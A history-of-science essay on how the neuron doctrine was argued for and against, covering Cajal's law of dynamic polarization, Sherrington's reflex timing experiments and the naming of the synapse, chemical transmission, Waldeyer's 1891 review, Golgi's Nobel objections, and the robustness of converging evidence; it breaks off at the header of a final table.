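Golgi also said that the law escaped "any kind of direct physiological analysis". This was largely fair, because Bethe's crab experiment had tested whether signals need the cell body, but Cajal had inferred their direction from anatomy. Golgi added that the law was only one interpretation of how nerves work, not an essential part of the neuron theory. He was right, since neurons could be separate cells even if signals ran both ways through them.

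The retina shows why the law is weak evidence for separate cells. Signals have to get from the rods and cones to the optic nerve whether the three rows of cells touch or fuse, so the arrows on Cajal's diagram would point the same way in a continuous network. He had to know where one cell ended before he could say that the signal left its axon and entered another cell's dendrite. In his Nobel lecture, he started from free endings and contacts and derived the direction of the impulse from them.

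The law was based on a pattern of nerve endings seen in stained tissue. That pattern counts against Golgi's network, but counting it again as evidence from the law would make the case for separate cells look stronger than it was.

The law was useful mainly because it let anatomists read circuits. They used it for decades, sometimes with care. In 1934 Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had trained with Cajal, drew arrows through part of the hippocampus and warned that his diagram would mean something different if signals could cross the junctions in both directions. The law also has more exceptions than Cajal knew. *Diversity of Axonal and Dendritic Contributions to Neuronal Output* (Goaillard, Moubarak and colleagues, 2020) lists mitral cells among the neurons whose dendrites also send signals, and amacrine cells among those that do so without an ordinary axon.

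The shape of a cell also does not force signals to travel one way. In 1897 Sherrington showed that an axon inside the central nervous system can carry an impulse backward, toward its own cell body. Thomson (2021), in *Circuits and Synapses*, points out that neither Nobel lecture mentioned this finding. Cajal did reply to it in his treatise, saying that it refuted only Van Gehuchten's belief that backward conduction was impossible, and that signals still travel forward in normal life. That defense is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why signals travel forward, as physiologists found they do in reflexes. If an axon can conduct in both directions, something outside the axon must keep signals moving forward.

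## What reflexes showed about the junction between cells

Charles Sherrington thought that a reflex runs only from sense organ to muscle because of what happens at the junction between nerve cells. He could see the junction no better than the anatomists could, but he could time an impulse through the reflex pathway, tire or drug the pathway, and compare the results with those from a length of nerve without junctions.

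### A name for the junction

Sherrington first needed a word for the place where nerve cells meet while he was revising a textbook by Michael Foster, his former teacher at Cambridge. Tansey (2022), in *The synapse*, pieces the story together from letters. Sherrington suggested "syndesm", from a Greek word for binding together. Foster consulted Arthur Verrall, a Greek scholar at Trinity College, who proposed "synapse" because it made a better adjective. The book, published in 1897, used the form "synapsis". Edward Schäfer, who had studied the nerves of jellyfish twenty years earlier, thought "junction" would do. Sherrington objected that "junction" implied a passive union, and he wanted a word for catching hold, as one wrestler does of another.

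The textbook's definition was cautious. "So far as our present knowledge goes", the tip of an axon branch is "not continuous with but merely in contact with" the next cell. According to the same passage, this break might allow the impulse to change in nature as it crosses. In a Toronto talk that August, which Brown and colleagues quote, Sherrington said only that conduction was "supposed to occur across an intervening substance".

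In 1897 the knowledge behind this definition was largely anatomical. Cajal had stayed with Sherrington in 1894, when he came to London to give the Royal Society's Croonian Lecture. *Cajal's Interactions with Sherrington and the Croonian Lecture* (De Carlos and Molnar, 2019) credits the invitation largely to Sherrington's influence. Sherrington took the idea of contact between separate nerve cells from anatomists, rather than discovering it from reflexes, and asked what a contact would do to an impulse.

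### A nerve compared with a reflex

In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*, Sherrington (1906) compared conduction along a nerve trunk (a bundle of nerve fibers) with conduction through a reflex arc (the whole path from sense organ to muscle). He worked mainly on dogs whose spinal cords he had cut through, so that the hind-leg reflexes ran without the brain. In the flexion reflex, a harmful or electrical stimulus to the foot makes the leg bend at the hip, knee and ankle. In the scratch reflex, rubbing or tickling the skin behind the shoulder makes the hind leg scratch.

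Most of a reflex arc consists of ordinary nerve, so if the arc behaves differently from a nerve trunk, the difference probably arises in the short stretch in the gray matter of the spinal cord, where nerve cells meet. Sherrington listed eleven differences, and the best known is delay.

In a nerve trunk, the time an impulse takes depends only on how far it has to go. Anyone who knows the length of a reflex arc can therefore work out how long the reflex would take if the arc were nerve all the way, and subtract that from the measured time:

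time spent at junctions = total reflex time − (path length / conduction speed) − the muscle's own delay

For the dog's flexion reflex, Sherrington used a path of two thirds of a meter and a speed of 3 centimeters per millisecond, which gives about 22 milliseconds of travel. He allowed another 5 milliseconds for the muscle to start pulling, for a total of about 27. Neither nerve travel nor the muscle explains any delay beyond that.

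| Flexion reflex | Total time (ms) | Left after subtracting 27 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest he recorded, strong stimulus | 22 | −5 |
| Not uncommon with strong stimuli | 30 | 3 |
| Usual range with milder stimuli | 60 to 120 | 33 to 93 |
| Longest he recorded | 200 | 173 |

The delay at a junction cannot be negative, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The most likely error is in the conduction speed, which came from frog nerve at 15 degrees Celsius, although Sherrington knew that Hermann von Helmholtz had measured faster conduction in warm-blooded animals. If the true speed were twice as high, the shortest reflex would leave 6 milliseconds for the junction instead of minus 5, and a reflex of 60 milliseconds would leave 44 instead of 33. The delay under strong stimuli is therefore too uncertain to prove much, but the delay under mild stimuli is too long for an error in the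 speed to explain.

Sherrington cared more about how the delay changed. A weak stimulus made it much longer, yet he knew of no good evidence that weak stimuli slowed conduction in a nerve trunk. The scratch reflex usually took 140 to 500 milliseconds to start, and once took more than three and a half seconds, even though it used the same motor nerves as the flexion reflex and didn't travel farther through nerve.

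Schäfer suggested that the delay might reveal how many junctions a pathway contained, and in 1908 Florence Buchanan estimated from experiments on frogs that an impulse takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to pass a single synapse, as Brown and colleagues report. Counting junctions this way requires a fairly constant delay at each one, but Sherrington's figures for one reflex varied several-fold. He explained the variation by supposing that a certain amount of influence has to cross the junction before the response becomes detectable, and that a weak stimulus takes longer to deliver that amount. If so, much of the time left over in the table is spent waiting for enough influence to arrive rather than crossing the junction.

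Sherrington also tested whether the delay came from making the connection. Several anatomists, including Cajal, had suggested that nerve cells might move to make contact before an impulse could pass. Sherrington started a flexion reflex and then suddenly strengthened the stimulus. If the idea was right, the extra contraction should have followed with much less delay, because the connection was already made. Over 30 trials, the first response took 48 milliseconds on average and the increase took 38, a difference he thought too small to support the idea. The difference looks larger after subtracting the 27 milliseconds of nerve and muscle time, which leaves 21 and 11. His better evidence was that the full-strength stimulus, applied from the start to a resting arc, gave a shorter delay than either, even though a resting arc would still have had to make its connections.

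### One-way passage, summation and after-discharge

Charles Bell, François Magendie and their followers found that stimulating the spinal end of a cut motor root produces no reflex and no sensation. Nerve fibers can conduct both ways, so the impulse must have traveled back to the motor cell and stopped there. Sherrington suggested that a membrane at the synapse might let an impulse through more easily in one direction than the other. The German physiologist Johannes Gad had proposed in 1884 that the dendrites of the motor cell conduct only toward its axon, which would mean that the impulse is blocked inside the cell rather than at the synapse.

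In summation, stimuli too weak to produce a response alone produce one when they follow one another. It is practically unknown in nerve trunks, but the scratch reflex depends on it. Sherrington could not produce that reflex with a single electric shock, however strong, but he could with a long series of very feeble ones. In one record the reflex appeared only at the fortieth double shock, nearly four seconds after the first. A single shock with no visible effect still made the next one more effective up to 1.4 seconds later, so the first shock had left some trace in the pathway.

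Reflexes also continue after the stimulus ends. When Sherrington stimulated the motor nerve of the muscles that bend the knee, they usually relaxed within 150 milliseconds of the end of the stimulus. When he made the same muscles contract through the flexion reflex, they often stayed contracted for 5 seconds after it ended, so the muscles themselves could not account for the difference. This continued contraction, called after-discharge, could last 10 to 15 seconds in another reflex, which straightens one hind leg when the skin of the other is stimulated.

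### Fatigue, oxygen and drugs

A reflex weakens if the stimulus continues, and fatigue in the muscle or the skin could explain this. Sherrington could largely rule out the muscle, because when the flexion reflex had tired, the same flexor muscles still contracted well in the scratch reflex. The skin was harder to exclude. A scratch reflex that had faded at one spot returned almost fresh when he stimulated another spot two centimeters away, as it would if nerve endings in the skin had tired. He thought it more likely that the fatigue was inside the spinal cord, probably at the first synapse, because it spread to neighboring spots of skin in much the same way as summation did. A few seconds of rest also restored much of the response. His experiment does not settle where the fatigue occurs.

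Nerve and reflex differ more sharply in how long they last without oxygen. In nitrogen, a frog's sciatic nerve keeps working for three to five hours, whereas a frog's spinal cord without circulation stops giving reflexes after about 45 minutes. In oxygen, such a cord keeps giving reflexes for twenty hours.

Sherrington and Miss Sowton perfused a cat's leg with diluted blood and found that about 0.3 percent chloroform stopped the calf muscle from responding to its nerve. That concentration is well above the level that depresses the heart, whereas many reflexes disappear at doses too small to affect the heart much. But they measured nerve conduction by the muscle's twitch, and the chloroform had also acted on the muscle and on its junction with the nerve. In one record, the muscle's response to direct stimulation also fell almost to zero. The nerve itself may therefore tolerate more than 0.3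 percent, which would make the difference between the dose that stops nerve conduction and the doses that abolish reflexes even larger.

Strychnine and tetanus toxin hardly affect a nerve trunk but change reflexes enormously. This shows that something in the gray matter is more delicate than nerve fiber, but gray matter contains cell bodies as well as synapses. Sherrington saw this difficulty and asked whether strychnine would still act in a preparation like Bethe's crab, whose reflexes had continued for a time without the motor cell bodies. He reported no such experiment.

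### From the differences to a surface

Sherrington looked for the source of these peculiarities partly by elimination. The gray matter contains supporting cells, nerve cell bodies, fine nerve branches, and the places where nerve cells meet. Supporting cells also occur in white matter, where conduction shows none of the peculiarities. Bethe's crab experiment was evidence against the cell bodies, and so were experiments on the spinal ganglia, where impulses pass by the cell bodies of sensory fibers. Sigmund Exner, and later Moore and Reynolds, had detected no delay in these ganglia, although two other groups had.

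That left the fine branches and the places where cells meet as possible causes. Many of the branches are plainly continuous with ordinary nerve fibers and differ mainly in being thinner, so Sherrington thought it "scarcely justifiable" to attribute such large differences to them. This is the weakest step in the argument, and a few pages later he allowed that slow conduction in the fine branches might conceivably explain the delay.

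Besides ruling out other explanations, he compared reflexes with conduction from a motor nerve to a muscle, which shows several of the same peculiarities, usually in a milder form. That junction has no nerve cell bodies, and physiologists generally agreed that nerve and muscle are not continuous there. If a border between two cells could produce these effects there, a border between cells in the spinal cord might produce them too.

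From this he inferred what he called a surface of separation. If the conducting substance of a nerve cell is fluid, and the fluid of one cell does not run into the next, there must be a surface between them, whether or not it is visible under a microscope. This surface acts as a membrane and could hold back diffusing substances, let electric charge build up, or pass ions more readily one way than the other.

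Both halves of that condition needed support from elsewhere. Sherrington called the membrane's existence "a structural question" for anatomists, and he cited evidence from stained tissue and Wallerian degeneration. He concluded that a surface was "likely", at least in the spinal cord of vertebrates, and that the peculiarities of reflexes "may" be largely due to it. He did not claim that physiology had shown the membrane to exist.

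### Could continuous tissue do the same?

If nerve cells do run together, the tissue between them might still have special properties. Thin fibers, for example, might conduct slowly. If the fine branches on the path of the flexion reflex added 5 millimeters, a delay of 33 milliseconds would require a speed of about 15 centimeters per second there, roughly 200 times slower than Sherrington's figure for nerve. That speed is possible, but it would have to rise more than tenfold under a strong stimulus, when the delay is only 3 milliseconds, and nerve fibers were not known to behave like that. Continuity is easier to defend if the fiber contains a patch that has to build up to a threshold before it passes anything on. Such a patch could sum weak stimuli, tire and respond to drugs, and it could work as a valve if its two sides differed.

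No single peculiarity of reflexes rules out a patch of this kind. A membrane across the inside of a continuous fiber would have the same electrical and chemical effects as a membrane between two cells. The experiments suggested a barrier somewhere in the gray matter, but anatomical evidence was needed to show that the barrier was the edge of a cell.

The reflexes were harder to reconcile with particular versions of the network. Gerlach's version joined motor cells through their dendrites, so an impulse sent backward into one motor cell should have spread to its neighbors and come out along other motor roots. Sherrington pointed out that it does not. Golgi's network had a similar problem, because the side branches of motor axons were supposed to feed into it. Adding a valve at every cell could save either theory, but the network would then conduct much like a set of separate cells.

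Inhibition was also hard to explain if an impulse simply spread through a region in all directions, as Golgi supposed, because the flexion reflex reliably excited one set of muscles and quieted the opposing set. When the reflex bent a dog's leg, the muscles that straighten the knee lost their tension at the same moment, and the knee jerk weakened or vanished. With a stronger stimulus, more of the bending muscles contracted and the effect spread to the opposite leg, but in Sherrington's experience the straightening muscles of the same leg never contracted.

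Golgi was closer to being right about nerve cells acting in groups. Sherrington found that the cells controlling a reflex seemed unable to act in isolation. When a strengthening flexion reflex spread from the knee to the hip, the hip muscles abruptly began contracting, as if their whole group of nerve cells had fired together. He compared these groups to the nerve net of a jellyfish. He thought they were made of separate cells that functioned as one, so he could accept much of what Golgi said about how nerve cells behave but reject his account of how they join.

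Jellyfish also seemed to offer a natural experiment because, according to Bethe, their nerve cells form a continuous net that conducts impulses in every direction. Sherrington thought it noteworthy that several animals whose nerve cells appeared continuous lacked one-way conduction. But the comparison depends on the anatomy being right, and Schäfer had found that the fibers of jellyfish were entirely distinct. If Schäfer was right, impulses can also pass both ways between separate cells, and one-way conduction is a poor sign of separation.

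### Nicotine and a second heart

The Cambridge physiologist John Langley found a way to act on the junction without disturbing the nerve. He worked on the sympathetic ganglia, clusters of nerve cells outside the spinal cord that help to control the internal organs. Some fibers that enter a ganglion end on its cells, and others run straight through. Tansey describes how Langley painted nicotine onto the ganglia, which stopped impulses from passing from the incoming fibers to the cells beyond. He could then tell which fibers ended in a ganglion and which only passed through.

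Nicotine had little effect on the spinal ganglia, which contain many cell bodies but no junctions between nerve cells. Sherrington contrasted them with a cluster of nerve cells that does contain junctions, as evidence that nicotine's effect there did not come from the cell bodies. This comparison makes nicotine a better test than chloroform or lack of oxygen, though the cell bodies in the two clusters might also differ in their sensitivity to nicotine.

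Langley then found that nicotine could imitate the nerve as well as block it. Applying it to a ganglion had the same effects as stimulating the nerve. Nicotine also acted on muscles that had lost their nerve supply, and curare, a plant poison, prevented this. According to Parker, Langley concluded that the drug combines with a "receptive substance". Since the muscle responded without a nerve, the substance had to belong to the muscle. The two sides of the junction therefore differed chemically, as one would expect of two cells. A continuous fiber could have a specialized patch there, but defenders of continuity would have had to explain why the chemistry changed where Cajal and others saw one cell end and another begin.

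Langley's student Thomas Elliott found that adrenaline has much the same effects as stimulating the sympathetic nerves, and in 1904 he suggested that adrenaline might be the substance "liberated when the nervous stimulus reaches the periphery". Three years later Walter Dixon stimulated an animal's vagus, the nerve that slows the heart, and showed that an extract of the animal's heart slowed another heart.

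The Austrian pharmacologist Otto Loewi usually gets the credit for demonstrating chemical transmission, with a 1921 experiment on frogs. He stimulated the vagus nerve of one heart, moved some of its fluid to a second heart, and saw the second heart slow down too. Loewi and others had trouble repeating this. Parker explains that the frog's vagus contains fibers that speed the heart as well as fibers that slow it, and that the slowing ones dominate only in winter, when Loewi happened to do the work. The cold laboratory also slowed the enzyme that destroys the active substance, acetylcholine. In 1927 Henry Dale and Harold Dudley showed convincingly that acetylcholine occurs in the animal body.

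The two hearts shared no tissue, so whatever slowed the second one had crossed in the fluid. This gave supporters of separate cells the mechanism they had lacked in the 1890s. The experiment did not show that the vagus and the heart muscle were separate, since a nerve that merged with the muscle could have released the same substance. The effect also took several hundred milliseconds, while a reflex can be over in a tenth of that time.

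### Inside a motor neuron

John Eccles, an Australian physiologist of Sherrington's school, believed that transmission at fast junctions was electrical, mainly because of its speed. In his view, the current from an arriving impulse excited the next cell directly. After Dale's group collected evidence in the 1930s that acetylcholine acts in ganglia and at voluntary muscles, Eccles moved to a compromise in which a slow chemical effect followed a fast electrical one. Sherrington was more receptive. Dale recalled telling him about the evidence, and Tansey quotes Sherrington's reply that peripheral synapses "must furnish some kind of analogy" for those of the central nervous system.

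Both camps took it for granted that the cells were separate, and disagreed about what crossed between them.

In the late 1940s, physiologists began recording from inside single muscle cells with very fine glass tubes. Paul Fatt and Bernard Katz altered the voltage of a muscle cell and found that its response to the nerve changed as the chemical theory predicted. Eccles still thought that the spinal cord was different. He and Jack Coombs built equipment that could record from a cat's motor neuron through a tube whose tip was less than a thousandth of a millimeter wide.

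Inhibition was the test case for the electrical theory, which easily explained how current from an active fiber could push the next cell toward firing, but not how it could make that cell less likely to fire. Eccles had proposed that small intermediate cells, which he called Golgi cells, produced inhibition, and he predicted that the motor neuron would therefore show a brief excitation followed by inhibition. Parker credits the philosopher Karl Popper with encouraging Eccles to state the idea precisely enough for an experiment to refute it.

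In 1951 and 1952 Eccles, Coombs and Lawrence Brock stimulated the nerve from an opposing muscle and recorded only the inhibition. They wrote that the result was "directly opposite to that predicted" and that the chemical theory was the only likely explanation left. Eccles conceded that if inhibition was chemical, excitation probably was too. Dale compared Eccles's change of mind to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus.

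This was also evidence about continuity, although nobody had designed the experiment to test it. If the last fiber in the pathway had been continuous with the motor neuron, some of its voltage change should have spread into the cell and pushed it toward firing. The recordings showed only a change away from firing. A connecting thread of the kind Held's theory required might have been too thin to carry a measurable current, but then it would have played no part in passing on the signal.

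The result did not hold for every junction. With the same recording methods, Edwin Furshpan and David Potter found junctions that pass excitation electrically, and Martin and Pilar found some that transmit electrically and chemically at the same time. When voltage spread from one cell to the next at an electrical junction, a physiologist could not tell from the recording alone whether the two cells had fused or were only in very close contact.

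## How Waldeyer combined the evidence in 1891, and how opponents answered

Wilhelm Waldeyer, director of the anatomical institute in Berlin, contributed no observations of his own to the case for separate nerve cells. He was skilled at organizing other researchers' scattered findings. In 1888 he reviewed more than 200 works on cell division, a subject on which he had never done an experiment, and proposed the word "chromosome". Scheuerlein, Henschke and Köckerling (2017), in *Wilhelm von Waldeyer-Hartz*, quote his remark that the word would either become established or "vanish into oblivion". In 1891 he brought together the research on nerve cells in much the same way.

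### What the review said

Waldeyer's review, whose title means "On some recent research in the anatomy of the central nervous system", appeared in the *Deutsche medizinische Wochenschrift*, a medical weekly, starting with issue 44 of 1891. Garrison and colleagues list five installments totaling nineteen pages. Golgi cites page 52, so he seems to have used the offprint that was also issued.

Waldeyer's review drew on work by His, Forel, Kölliker, Retzius, Lenhossék, Nansen and Cajal, among others. DeFelipe writes that studies with Golgi's stain formed its core. In the conclusions that Golgi later quoted, Waldeyer called the nerve units "anatomically and genetically independent of each other". By "genetically" he meant their origin in the embryo.

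That sentence contains two of the four claims in the neuron doctrine, the one about origin and the one about the adult cell. Survival after injury isn't in the passage, and Golgi lists it among the points that others added. On function, Waldeyer said only that the new research let anatomists mark off the anatomical and functional parts of the nervous system more precisely. The evidence for the four claims was uneven in 1891:

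| Claim | Evidence available by 1891 | Evidence still to come |
|---|---|---|
| One cell of origin | His's human embryos, Cajal's growth cones in chicks | Harrison's operations and cultures |
| One cell in the adult | Golgi's stain, methylene blue in simpler animals | Methylene blue and reduced silver in adult mammals |
| One unit of survival | Waller's cut nerves, the cell losses that Gudden and Forel found | Silver stains of regrowing nerves |
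| One unit of function | Mostly inference from anatomy | Sherrington's reflex experiments |

Waldeyer thought that a nerve unit could conduct in either direction. In his account, motor impulses traveled only from the cell body to the endings, but sensory impulses could go both ways. He divided the unit into a body, a fiber and terminal branches, with no separate place for the dendrites, which receive the signal in Cajal's scheme, the law of dynamic polarization. Cajal had presented this scheme at a medical congress in Valencia in June 1891, about four months before Waldeyer's first installment. Many people later treated its rule about direction as part of the neuron doctrine, but Waldeyer's founding statement of the doctrine did not include it.

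The evidence about adult cells worried the German neurologist Ludwig Edinger, even though his own research kept leading him to the view of Waldeyer, Cajal and His. In *Bericht über die Leistungen auf dem Gebiet der Anatomie des Centralnervensystems*, he reviewed the 162 works on the anatomy of the central nervous system that appeared in 1891. He admitted that anyone looking at a good Golgi slide finds it hard to see anything except the dense interlacing that Golgi described. The case for separate cells rested on slides in which only a few cells or fibers had turned black, and Edinger felt uneasy about relying on partial stains.

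He therefore welcomed Retzius's work with methylene blue. Retzius injected the dye into living crustaceans, worms, lancelets and hagfish and found that the branches of their nerve cells ended freely, lying against one another without sticking together. Edinger thought this settled the matter for those animals, but Apáthy later reported threads passing from one nerve cell into the next in worms. The question also remained open for mammals, and the American anatomist Frank Baker, in *Recent Discoveries in the Nervous System* (1893), regretted that the method was poorly suited to higher animals.

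### Why people listened in 1891

Wilhelm His and Forel had reached the main conclusion four years earlier, but most scientists had ignored them. Parent suggests they were ignored because they were the first to seriously challenge the prevailing view. They also published in less prominent places than Waldeyer, who chose a weekly that doctors across Germany read. His's paper appeared in the proceedings of the Saxon academy of sciences, and Forel's in a slow-moving psychiatric journal.

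The evidence had improved too. When His and Forel wrote, nobody had clear pictures of how axons end in the brain. Cajal published some in 1888 and took his slides to Berlin in October 1889, where he won over Albert von Kölliker.

Kölliker was an unusually valuable convert because neither his earlier opinion nor his loyalties gave him a reason to side with Cajal, who was then unknown. He had supported a nerve network himself, and according to *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal and his research*, Gerlach was enthusiastic about Kölliker's ideas on fusion. Kölliker was also a friend of Golgi's. In a chapter of *Honoring Santiago Ramón y Cajal (1852-1934), 'an exemplary man'* (Porras Gallo and Báguena, 2019), Pedro Mestres-Ventura describes their friendship as sincere and notes that Kölliker later proposed both Golgi and Cajal for the Nobel Prize. According to Scientific American's *Know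 Your Neurons*, the Berlin demonstration made him give up the network altogether, though he also repeated the work in his own laboratory.

As president of the German Anatomical Society, Kölliker could also make others pay attention. He put Cajal in touch with Retzius, His, Van Gehuchten and Waldeyer. In 1891 Kölliker opened the society's meeting in Munich with an address on how the elements of the nervous system are related. Tixier-Vidal (2010) writes in *De la théorie cellulaire à la théorie neuronale* that Cajal's work finally convinced Waldeyer.

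By then many anatomists were already moving toward this view. Wilhelm His had spoken on the origin and connections of nerve cells at an international medical congress in Berlin in 1890, and Kölliker and Waldeyer joined the discussion. Edinger wrote that most authors now regarded the nerve cell as a unit. He listed half a dozen general accounts of the new findings, including ones by His, Kölliker, Van Gehuchten and Lenhossék. He called Waldeyer's the fullest and clearest, but said that his own two previous annual reports had already covered most of its content.

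Parent therefore slightly overstates the review's influence, at least among specialists, in saying that it played a major role in the downfall of the reticular theory. Many specialists already held the opinion that the review spread. Waldeyer added the word "neuron" for the cell body with all its extensions, which authors before 1891 had to describe. Having a single word made the idea easier to teach and to attack.

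Parent reports that Forel resented seeing worldwide credit go to Waldeyer, who had not made a single observation in support of the theory, and thinks this probably contributed to Forel's gradual withdrawal from brain anatomy. Forel's complaint about priority was justified, but his own evidence came mainly from injured nerves and would probably not have persuaded the field without Cajal's stained cells and His's embryos. Scheuerlein, Pape-Köhler and Köckerling (2021), in *Wilhelm Waldeyer*, cite a judgment that Waldeyer's merit lay less in original research than in summarizing and naming new ideas.

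The idea soon reached readers outside Germany. Baker pointed out that the 1891 edition of *Quain's Anatomy* and the 1887 American edition of *Gray's Anatomy* still described nerve fibers and nerve cells as two different elements. In his 1893 lecture in Washington, he used evidence from embryos, severed nerves and Golgi's stain to argue that cell and fiber are parts of one unit, and he said flatly that Gerlach's network did not exist.

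### Agreement, then second thoughts

Rosenthal wrote in *Der gegenwärtige Stand der Neuronlehre* (1901) that the doctrine was accepted rapidly and, for a few years, almost universally. He reviewed two surveys of the debate, one by the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the other by the physiologist Max Verworn. Verworn thought the doctrine had succeeded because the microscopic study of tissue, embryology, and the study of disease and injury had all led to it. Physiologists had contributed very little.

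Rosenthal notes that anatomists ignored Apáthy's first publications while he alone contradicted the early consensus. They paid as little attention to Dogiel, who objected to the neuron doctrine in 1893 after seeing connected cells in retinas stained with methylene blue. The argument reopened only when Apáthy published his detailed study and Bethe extended the work to vertebrates. By 1898 the literature on the neuron doctrine included more than 400 items.

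Hoche was struck by how far the answer depended on the method. Silver chromate showed free endings, and the stains for neurofibrils showed continuity everywhere. Held's procedure showed free endings in young animals and fused ones later. Hoche took the claims separately and reached a mixed verdict:

- Neurons do develop from single cells, and nothing in the work on neurofibrils had shaken this.
- In the adult, the neuron can no longer count as a separate anatomical unit.
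- Evidence from disease and animal experiments still requires us to treat it as a unit of survival and of function.

Hoche also accepted that a continuous network could explain the sharp limits of damage if each cell body nourished its own zone. He conceded that separate neurons were the simpler explanation, but added that the simplest explanation need not be the right one.

Verworn's conclusion sounds much more favorable to the doctrine. He said it would be refuted only if someone showed that the supposed single cell was really several cells, and nobody had done so. Yet he thought it most probable that in adult animals many neurons are joined, either by their living substance or by fibrils. He could still defend the doctrine because he considered only one claim essential, that the nerve cell and its fiber are a single cell. Rosenthal agreed with both men. He saw that they held nearly the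 same view and differed mainly in what they meant by "neuron doctrine".

Around 1900, two careful surveys abandoned or nearly abandoned the claim that adult neurons are separate. The new fibril stains seemed to provide direct evidence on that claim, and the best replies to this evidence, such as Cajal's re-examination of Bethe's slides, had not yet appeared. The claims about neurons' origin and survival had held up much better, and they did not depend on seeing a gap between cells.

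### Golgi's answer

Golgi had opposed the doctrine from the start. In 1891, the year of Waldeyer's review, he published two papers, one in Italian and one in French, arguing that his network ruled out isolated conduction. He wrote that no cell is connected with only one fiber, and no fiber with only one cell. According to Edinger, Golgi declined to say whether the fibers merged or only interlaced. His fullest reply to Waldeyer came fifteen years later, in his Nobel lecture.

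Golgi began his lecture by saying that people generally recognized the doctrine to be "going out of favour". He also granted that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists still supported it, and that no doctor could feel up to date without accepting it "like articles of faith". Both statements are plausible, because the textbook view had changed little while specialists had spent nearly ten years arguing about neurofibrils.

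Golgi then insisted on Waldeyer's original definition. Many writers had begun to use "neuron" as just another word for a nerve cell, which left little to dispute, because anatomists had long known that cells are continuous with nerve fibers. Golgi wanted to argue about whether the cells were independent, so he held his opponents to that stronger claim to prevent them from retreating as Verworn had.

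In the rest of the lecture, Golgi examined the doctrine's claims that the neuron is a unit in the embryo, in the adult and in function. He argued that the evidence for each claim did not prove that neurons are independent, because early separation might not last, a dying fiber need not mark the edge of a cell, and the law of dynamic polarization was only one interpretation.

Golgi was just as strict with some of the evidence for his own side, including Apáthy's findings in worms, so the lecture is more careful than its reputation suggests.

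The three parts differ greatly in length. The adult cell takes up nearly twenty of the twenty-nine printed pages, and much of that covers Golgi's own network and the inner structure of nerve cells. Function gets about two pages, in which he also discusses the localization of functions in the brain.

Golgi said that functionally independent neurons would have had some indirect support if each function had its own sharply bounded area of the brain. But experiments had shown that the borders are imprecise and that one region can sometimes take over from another. He thought this was because of anatomy, since a single fiber may connect with a great many cells, some of them far apart. He preferred to speak of territories, each with certain fibers predominating, that merge gradually into their neighbors.

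This was a reasonable description of the brain but a poor argument against separate cells. A separate neuron with a widely branching axon can also reach many cells in distant places. We would also expect overlapping branches to blur the borders between regions, whether or not the branches fuse.

Golgi concluded that none of Waldeyer's arguments for the independence of the neuron "will stand examination". This claim was stronger than what he had shown. In most cases he had argued that the evidence was inconclusive, which is a reason to suspend judgment rather than reject the doctrine. His main positive evidence was the diffuse nerve network, which other anatomists could not confirm in the form he described.

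Golgi also left some of the opposing evidence unanswered. He mentioned Forel only as agreeing that contact might be enough to pass on a signal, and said nothing about the sharply limited cell loss in Forel's guinea pig. He did not discuss Sherrington's reflex experiments, and Harrison's cultures came a year later. Because he considered each kind of evidence separately, he could give a different reason to doubt each one. He never explained why embryos, injuries and stains should all suggest the same unit if that unit did not exist.

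### Up to 1933

DeFelipe calls the neuron doctrine the most accepted account of the nervous system by the end of the nineteenth century, and Cajal's honors suggest the same. He received an honorary doctorate from Cambridge in 1894, another from Würzburg in 1896, and the International Congress of Medicine's Moscow award in 1900, according to *Santiago Ramón y Cajal*, an exhibition page from CSIC, Spain's national research council. But the dispute continued. Scheuerlein and colleagues name Golgi, Franz Nissl, Apáthy, Held and Bethe as the main opponents, all respected researchers whose stains or discoveries their rivals used.

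The reticular theory still had supporters in 1933, when Cajal, then about eighty, published his last major defense of the neuron doctrine, *¿Neuronismo o Reticularismo?* ("Neuronism or Reticularism?"). By then, physiologists arguing over how signals cross the synapse took the border between cells for granted, but anatomists still had no instrument that could show it.

Cajal's final formulation of the neuron doctrine, published in 1935, the year after his death, treats the neuron as a unit of anatomy, development, function, nourishment, disease and electrical activity. In 1891, Waldeyer had asserted only the first two outright.

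## How much the agreement of these methods proved

Max Verworn believed that the neuron doctrine succeeded because studies of tissue, embryos and injuries had all led to it. Golgi considered each kind of evidence separately and found a reason to doubt it. Both could be right about the individual findings, because several inconclusive results can add up to a strong case. Whether they do depends on how the methods that produced them could go wrong.

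### Why agreement counts

The English philosopher William Whewell called this kind of reasoning consilience. In 1840 he listed "a consilience of inductions from various classes of facts" among the marks of a true theory, according to *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*. Coko describes the idea as an argument from coincidence. A false hypothesis might fit the facts its author designed it to fit, but it would be unlikely to fit several other kinds by accident. Nineteenth-century philosophers usually applied the argument to things that nobody could observe, and the border between two nerve cells was one of those. *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* says that later writers mean something considerably different by "consilience". The case for the neuron doctrine is closer to the later sense, in which several methods support one claim.

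Whewell thought that success of this sort "could not result from anything but the truth of the theory". The American philosopher William Wimsatt was more careful. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. Suppose that each of m methods has a probability p of misleading us, and that they go wrong independently. The probability that all of them mislead us at once is then

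p^m

If three methods each fail one time in five, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in 125. Even poor methods can therefore make a good case together, provided they would fail for different reasons.

Philosophers of science have long accepted that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than uniform evidence, other things being equal, as *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences* notes. But people often assume, without checking, that their methods are independent. Wimsatt's example comes from a dispute over whether natural selection acts on whole groups of animals as well as on individuals. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of the question. They were built by different people, some of them sympathetic to group selection, yet almost all the models predicted that it would rarely matter. But when Wade tested it on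 flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe a mistake closer to the study of nerve cells. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a small structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. One of them, Fitz-James, saw it with light and electron microscopes, in cells preserved by several methods, and in living bacteria with a special stain. Others purified mesosomes and tried to work out what they did. New ways of preserving bacteria have since helped persuade most scientists that the mesosome was an artifact. Fitz-James's evidence looked varied but depended on a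 shared technique for preparing the samples.

### What each kind of evidence could exclude

The five kinds of evidence about nerve cells did not all test the same claim. Each needed a further assumption to bear on whether adult cells are separate.

| Evidence | What it assumes | What it counts against | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
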